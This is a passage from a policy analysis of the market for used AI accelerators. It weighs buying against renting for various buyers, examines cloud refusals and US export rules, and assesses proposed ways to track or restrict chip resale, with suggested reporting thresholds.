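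The owner also has to pay for power and space, so the true break-even point comes later:

break-even hours = purchase price / (hourly rent − hourly running cost)

Electricity to run an A100 and its share of the site's equipment costs about 10 cents an hour. Hosting at $200 a month per kilowatt adds 22 cents, for a total of about 32 cents an hour.

| Purchase price per A100 | Break-even at $1.35 an hour | Break-even at $2.00 an hour |
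|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 6 months | 4 months |
| $6,200 | 8 months | 5 months |
| $10,800 | 14 months | 9 months |

The lowest price is the top of a reseller's range in Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026). It covers only the chips, so a buyer who also needs servers and a network would pay closer to the price in the second row.

These figures assume that the chips are always busy. A renter can stop paying when the work stops, but an owner has already paid for the chips. If a $6,200 chip is busy only half the time and the owner pays for power and space throughout, it takes almost two years to break even at $1.35 an hour. An engineer paid $200,000 a year also adds about 10 cents an hour to the cost of each chip in a 240-chip cluster, but almost nothing in a 9,600-chip cluster.

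The table also makes ownership look better than it is, because few customers with a choice would rent A100s for training. Judging by peak speed, a B200 does the work of 7.2 A100s. It rents for about $5.65 an hour, so the work an A100 does in an hour costs about 78 cents on a B200. Compared with renting a B200, a $6,200 A100 takes about 18 months of constant use to pay for itself.

A single 90-day training run of 10^24 operations costs about $7.1 million on used A100s bought at $6,200 each, including power and hosting. Renting 144 B200s for the same period costs about $1.8 million. A startup that needs only one model and has a cloud willing to serve it should rent rather than buy.

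### Time to get started

Renting is also usually faster, unless every provider is sold out, as many were in March 2026. No one has published how long it takes to buy, install and test a used cluster, but there are figures for some of the steps. Exit Technologies ships about a week after the buyer finalizes the order. Operators of new clusters needed weeks of records to identify their unreliable servers, and a buyer of a used cluster should expect the same.

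Finding a site probably takes longest. A few servers fit in an existing machine room, and a university might have them working within a month or two. The 240-chip cluster needs liquid cooling and roughly 190 kilowatts, so three to six months seems realistic. The 9,600-chip cluster needs nearly eight megawatts. Six months to a year would be quick, and a buyer who needs a new grid connection could wait years. These times are guesses and assume the buyer can pay at once.

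Delay puts a buyer behind its competitors even if the chips are cheap, because training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.7 to 6 a year, starting six months late sets a developer back about as much as starting on time with 40 to 60% less compute.

### One refusal and many

A customer refused by one cloud company can try the next, and moving to a new provider is much cheaper than building a cluster. If a group approaches 20 providers and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing it, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 50 providers, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

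Providers don't decide independently whom to refuse. They read the same news, fear the same lawsuits and follow the same government orders. Larger jobs also have fewer possible providers. Dozens of companies might rent out 64 GPUs, but only a handful can supply 10,000, so a few refusals can stop a large customer while a small one can go elsewhere. Used hardware therefore matters most to groups that need a lot of compute, or that nearly every provider wants to avoid because of their reputation or nationality.

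In November 2026, the US government issued a rule that imposes this broader kind of refusal. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers already serving such customers on that scale have 90 days to get a license, or they may face export restrictions themselves.

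The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, so the limit is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. In 90 days, 2,400 A100s could do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, ten times as many as Core 4 Solutions' 240-chip cluster. A small Chinese startup could therefore legally rent far more computing power than it could afford to buy, as long as the data center's other Chinese customers hadn't used up the allowance and the provider was willing to take the trouble.

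Many providers may not be. NVIDIA had already set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centers serving Chinese companies. Asian data centers were looking for American customers to fill their spare capacity, and rental prices had dipped (Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). B300s cost several times more inside China. A broad refusal thus makes compute more expensive for the customers it targets and cheaper for everyone else, which makes it easier for a group that only one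 or two clouds have refused to find another provider.

### How carefully smaller clouds check customers

Almost nothing is known about what refusal costs these buyers. In 2023, Egan and Heim wrote that US cloud providers were not required to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. They proposed requiring checks modeled on those in banking, but only above a set amount of compute. Providers would work together to stop customers from evading the limit by splitting their work among providers.

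The November 2026 rule requires data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). That check is mainly about nationality, so a provider could carry it out perfectly and still rent to an American group that three other clouds had dropped for misuse.

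The state of the market probably matters as much as the rules. A provider with a waiting list loses nothing by turning away a doubtful customer, but one with empty servers and a loan to repay has a strong reason to accept. If so, smaller clouds should have been pickier in March 2026 than the Asian data centers looking for tenants in November, but nobody has tested this. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by sending the same rental requests to 50 providers from customers with different backgrounds and recording the questions each provider asks.

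### Four buyers

The table below compares four buyers. The university group and the startup have lost one cloud provider but could move to another, so they suffer these losses only if they choose to own. The other two have no provider left. Each buyer spends its budget on used A100s and a year of power and hosting, except that the university has a free machine room and so pays for electricity but not hosting. The group with $3 million pays $10,800 a chip, the price in the smaller of the two clusters on sale, and the others pay $6,200.

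| Buyer and budget | Used A100s | Extra cost of first 90-day run | Delay | 90-day run on owned A100s | 90-day run on B200s rented with the whole budget | Inference (tokens a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group, $225,000 | 32 | $150,000 | 1 to 2 months | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 billion |
| Startup, $9.2 million | 1,032 | $5.3 million | 3 to 9 months | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 38 billion |
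| Refused group, $3 million | 220 | $2.2 million | 3 to 6 months | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 billion |
| Refused group, $60 million | 6,700 | $35 million | 6 to 12 months or more | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 250 billion |

The extra cost is the cost of buying the A100s minus the cost of renting enough B200s to do the same work. This calculation assumes the A100s are worthless after one run, although the owner could keep using them or sell them. ServerNews valued the main parts of the eBay cluster at a little under half its asking price. If the group with $60 million recovered that share, its extra cost would fall from $35 million to about $15 million.

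That group could pay the $59.7 million asking price for the whole eBay cluster, but the remaining $300,000 would cover only about four days of power and hosting. If the dealer is willing to split the lot, the group could buy about 6,700 chips and have enough left to run them for a year.

All four buyers end up with a much smaller single run than they could have rented. A renter can spend a year's budget in three months on several times as many chips, while an owner has to spread the same work over the life of the hardware. The group with $3 million loses the most, since its run would be an eighth the size of a rented one. The group with $60 million could still do more arithmetic in 90 days than either of the 2025 open models in the earlier comparison required, but it would start late and need a first-rate engineering team.

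Inference is a much smaller problem. The last column uses the speed that Cao and colleagues measured for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight A100s, about 3,400 tokens per second for ordinary conversations, and assumes steady demand. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, even the university group could handle about a million exchanges a day. Each server can also start work as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the cluster. A refused group that only wants to keep an existing model of that size running needs one server, which would cost about $50,000 to $86,000 at Core 4 Solutions' asking prices and could be working within a few weeks.

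## Whether resale can be tracked or restricted

A dealer in the United States can sell used A100s to another American company much as it would any other old server equipment. Export law matters mainly when the chips leave the country or when the seller knows they will serve certain foreign customers.

### What the law asks of a reseller

US export rules treat new and used chips alike and cover three kinds of transaction. An export sends a chip out of the US, a reexport moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or its use within a foreign country. A Malaysian firm that sells its old H100s is therefore still subject to US rules, whether the buyer is in Malaysia or another foreign country.

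The October 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800 units of total processing performance, a measure the November 2026 rule on remote access also uses. An A100 scores 4,992, just above the threshold, and an H100 about 15,800. Sending either chip to China, or to a company elsewhere whose parent is headquartered there, requires a license. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US still allows sales of the H200 to China case by case. The US presumably treats the less capable A100 and H100 no more strictly. The V100 scores only 2,000, so a dealer can ship it to most of the world without a license, though sanctions on particular countries and buyers still apply.

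Federal rules don't seem to require someone selling chips within the US to get a license, report the sale or ask what the chips are for. The exceptions depend on what the seller knows. A dealer can't go ahead with a sale if it knows the buyer will export the chips illegally. It also needs a license if it knows the chips will be used to provide remote access restricted by the November 2026 rule, which mainly covers access for Chinese companies.

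The export rules don't require a dealer to turn away an American group that every cloud company has refused to serve because of misuse, since the group falls under neither exception.

Enforcement after a sale is weak even where the rules apply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rely on somebody being able to check who is using a chip and notice if it moves to a third country. The controls provide no way to do either.

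### Bills before Congress

The *Chip Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would have the Commerce Department set standards for verifying that AI chips haven't been smuggled. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the advocacy group American Compass. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales of Blackwell chips such as the B200 to China for at least 18 months.

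In July, senators planned to put all three bills into the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). Semafor reported in August that the White House was opposed. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed them (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed, and congressional leaders were expected to release the defense bill's text within days. None of the three bills was law as of December 5, 2026. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so some version will probably become law, though its wording could still change.

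The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House defense bill in June, shows what resellers might face. Within a year, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a periodic inspection, a written assurance from a trusted company, or an electronic location check. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and could require sellers and distributors to supply this information.

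The text makes no exception for used chips, so a dealer who exported A100s after the rule took effect would have to comply. But it covers only data center products and doesn't apply to chips inside the US. A foreign owner that keeps its old chips in place for its own use wouldn't trigger the requirement.

A small dealer would find it hard to give the written assurance, because the company providing it has to keep continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. A cloud company can do that in its own foreign data center, but a broker who ships two servers to a university in Brazil loses control of them on delivery. The remaining options are inspections or location checks, and the cost of an inspector's visits could easily wipe out the profit on two old servers.

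In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection is reasonable. The bill would let Commerce choose a stricter schedule, so how strict inspections are would depend on the regulations.

### Which measures can reach chips already sold

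Proposals to control chips after their first sale differ in how much they rely on the chip itself. The readiness ratings below are Ansari's, and the last two columns show how those ratings apply to used hardware.

| Measure | Readiness | A100s and V100s already sold | H100s already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Yes | Yes |
| Registry of transfers | Near-term | Yes, if owners declare them | Yes, if owners declare them |
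| Electronic location check | Near-term | Not with much confidence | Possibly, after a software update |
| Metering or an off-switch | Needs research and development | No | Only weakly |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative | No | No |

Under a registry, the maker would give each chip an identifier and report its first buyer. The seller or reseller would then report each new owner, and the last owner would report the chip's destruction. Officials could compare each company's registered total with what inspectors find. New chips would be easy to enter because so few factories make them. Ansari notes that in 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could produce chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation.

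Old chips can be registered by serial number, without any special feature. The difficulty is that their ownership history is missing, because NVIDIA has no reason to know about resales. A government could ask current owners to declare their chips and forbid dealers to handle undeclared ones. Many old chips would then be registered the next time they came up for sale, but registering those that stayed with one owner would depend on that owner's honesty.

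**A location check** measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away from it. Checks from several servers narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

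The server also has to verify that the answer comes from the right chip. The H100 has secret keys built in at the factory and a protected area for running sensitive programs, which could make this possible. NVIDIA introduced the protected area with the H100, so the A100 and V100 lack it. H100s already in use could in principle support the check through new software, if their owners install it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since said that NVIDIA's own staff told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond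 to requests for comment.

Location checks were designed to catch smuggling and are much less useful for tracking resale. A chip sold to another company in the same city gives almost the same reading before and after the sale. Officials still need a registry or an inspector to learn who has it.

**Limits built into the chip** would be the strongest restriction. In one design, thousands of small circuits across the chip each hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner gets a new license. Ansari puts each circuit at under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. In a milder scheme, a chip with an expired license would slow to 1% of its normal speed.

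Nobody can add such circuits to a finished chip. The H100 does have counters that record how many operations it performs, but NVIDIA meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an uncooperative owner. New designs would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Even if chip firms started now, the new chips would not be common until 2032 to 2034, and they would reach the secondary market some years after that.

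A limit on links between chips would allow fast communication only within an approved group and slow communication with chips outside it to less than one gigabyte per second. This would affect buyers of used hardware more than most, because they often combine chips from several sellers and would need approval for each new combination. The limit may be becoming less effective, though, since startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines connected over the ordinary internet.

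Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require an off-switch or any physical change to the hardware. The realistic tools for chips now in use are therefore paperwork, inspections and, for H100s, location checks.

### A limit of 16 H100s

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require any group of chips faster than 16 H100s to be in a monitored site. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would not be controlled.

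The chip limit fits the limits on training runs fairly well. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s take 18 days to do 10^22 operations and five years to do 10^24. An owner who stayed within the chip limit could therefore carry out, with no inspector present, a run that needs approval, but would be unlikely to attempt a banned one.

Governments would introduce the agreement in stages, building on current rules. They would bring existing chips under control, counting used chips like any others, by combining compulsory reporting with sales records, intelligence, electricity data, short-notice inspections and whistleblower protection.

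Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Cao and colleagues' cluster of 128 V100s has the same peak speed, but its parts cost $22,000 in March 2026, about 4% as much.

This comparison shows that the price of new hardware is a poor guide to who would come under the limit. A buyer spending half a million dollars is probably a company with investors, while a university department or a few enthusiasts could afford $22,000. For the same reason, a rule based on money, such as reporting every chip purchase above $500,000, would miss a good deal of old hardware. A limit in H100-equivalents avoids that problem because it ignores price.

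Even at equal peak speed, the V100s are less useful because they have slower links, aging software and higher power use. A buyer who wanted a hundred times as many also couldn't assume the same price per chip.

A low limit also means tracking many owners. Fifty A100s are enough to reach it, and NVIDIA has sold two to three million, enough for 40,000 to 60,000 holdings of that size. The actual number must be far lower, because most A100s are in large data centers, but it could rise as those data centers sell them.

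Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead in the field, could expose confidential information, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also say governments don't yet have the political will for it. They think the risk of human extinction justifies these drawbacks, but a reader who thinks that risk is very small will find the 16-chip limit hard to defend.

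### How many chips governments could find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, examine the scale at which agreements of this kind stop being enforceable. They divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, controlling new ones, and finding existing undeclared ones. They expect finding undeclared chips to fail first as the limit gets lower. Most resold accelerators are in this undeclared group.

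Ownership is easier to trace than location. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing only about 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

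The 15.7 million figure may be too optimistic for resale. Epoch AI works largely from company disclosures and sales, so if a company sells its old A100s without disclosing it, they may remain under its name in the data.

Physical searches work for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings and use similar amounts of power. One study of satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

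They attach several caveats to the 10,000 figure. It rests on that one study, which used public data. A more thorough search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may do better than outside researchers. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. With deliberate concealment, they can't rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. They also leave out gaming cards and the legal obstacles to searching.

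Because old chips need more power for the same work, a cluster of them becomes visible at a lower total computing speed. If a site draws twice the rated power of its chips, 10 megawatts can run 12,500 A100s, which together are only as fast as about 3,900 H100s. The 9,600 A100s that Core 4 Solutions advertised on eBay would draw nearly eight megawatts, a little below the 10-megawatt threshold. The same company's 240-chip cluster would draw less than 0.2 megawatts.

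Searches can't enforce a limit of 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues don't rely on them alone. For smaller holdings, governments would depend on owners' declarations, dealers' records and people willing to report violations. That may be enough for ordinary businesses, which mostly obey the law and have auditors, but it is much less likely to be enough for a group that has decided to ignore the rules.

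### The case against restricting resale

Restrictions would fall hardest on the buyers with the least money, because a fixed cost per chip adds proportionally more to the price of a cheap chip. If reporting a transfer took $30 of a dealer's time, it would add 50% to the price of a $60 V100 but less than 1% to that of a $5,000 A100. A professor buying four servers also probably lacks the lawyers that a large cloud company has to deal with export forms.

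An owner who risks a fine for selling to the wrong customer may scrap working chips instead, particularly old ones that would sell for little. That would raise the price of the chips still on the market. Dealers might also refuse buyers from whole countries rather than check each one.

A registry would also contain sensitive information, such as where expensive equipment is and how much computing power each company has, which would be useful to thieves and competitors. Some refused customers have done nothing illegal, and a government could use a list of chip owners to pressure them. Huizenga's amendment directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity, and to be flexible where foreign privacy laws conflict with the rules. That would help with data leaks, but it wouldn't stop a government from misusing its own records.

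The most serious objection to restricting resale is that it may achieve little. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B already exceed the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Most fine-tuning needs only one used server, and no plausible resale rule would stop a group from getting one. Buyers turned away by dealers could also use gaming cards, which Huizenga's amendment does not cover. As compute needs fall, any limit also covers less each year unless governments lower it.

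Supporters of controls have good replies to part of this. Open models reduce the need to train, but the number of chips still determines how much work a model can do. At the speed Cao and colleagues measured on a server with eight A100s, 9,600 A100s running a 70-billion-parameter model could produce about four million tokens per second, 1,200 times as many as that one server. A group that wanted to run a great many copies of an open model would still need a large cluster. Developers may also stop releasing their best models.

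Other complaints are about how large a sale or holding must be before a rule applies. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale hardware, and a registry can be confidential and cover only large holdings. These replies make a decent case for tracking sales of a thousand chips, but not for tracking every old V100, which would be expensive and would probably prevent very little.

### Catching large purchases and sparing small ones

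Governments and researchers have used or suggested quite different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposed agreements. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025), would require a license for clusters above 10^17 operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would require one above 10^18. The table compares the 16-bit speed of the three used clusters with these and other thresholds.

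| Threshold | H100-equivalents | A100s | 128 V100s | 240 A100s | 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' limit | 16 | 50 | Over | Over | Over |
| *A Narrow Path* license | 100 | 320 | Under | Under | Over |
| November 2026 remote access rule | 760 | 2,400 | Under | Under | Over |
| *Keep the Future Human* license | 1,000 | 3,200 | Under | Under | Over |
| 2023 executive order | 101,000 | 320,000 | Under | Under | Under |

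The two government thresholds are there only for comparison, since neither would apply to these clusters today.

A reporting threshold between 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents would distinguish fairly well between the buyers considered so far. It would exempt a university with 32 A100s and the refused group with $3 million, but cover the eBay cluster and the refused group with $60 million. The startup with 1,032 A100s, or about 330 H100-equivalents, would have to report if the threshold were 100 but not if it were 1,000.

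Reporting at that level would be cheap because a few employees could read every report and telephone the buyers. If owners sell 1% of two million A100s each year, at most 20 sales can involve a thousand chips or more. If they sell 10%, the maximum is 200. Lowering the threshold to 50 A100s would raise the maximum to 400 or 4,000 sales, which a government could still manage, but the rule would cover many more small firms.

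The simplest version would require dealers to verify the buyer's identity, record the serial numbers and report large sales. Since a buyer can build up a large holding gradually from several dealers, the reporting duty would have to cover the owner's total as well as each sale, much as Egan and Heim proposed for customers who use several clouds.

Data center landlords and electricity companies could fill some of the gaps in tracking. Assuming total draw is twice the chips' rated power, a thousand A100s need about 800 kilowatts, which few buyers can get without renting data center space or requesting a larger grid connection. Requiring data center landlords to report tenants with large numbers of accelerators would cover chips resold before any registry existed, without affecting someone running one server at a university or in an office.
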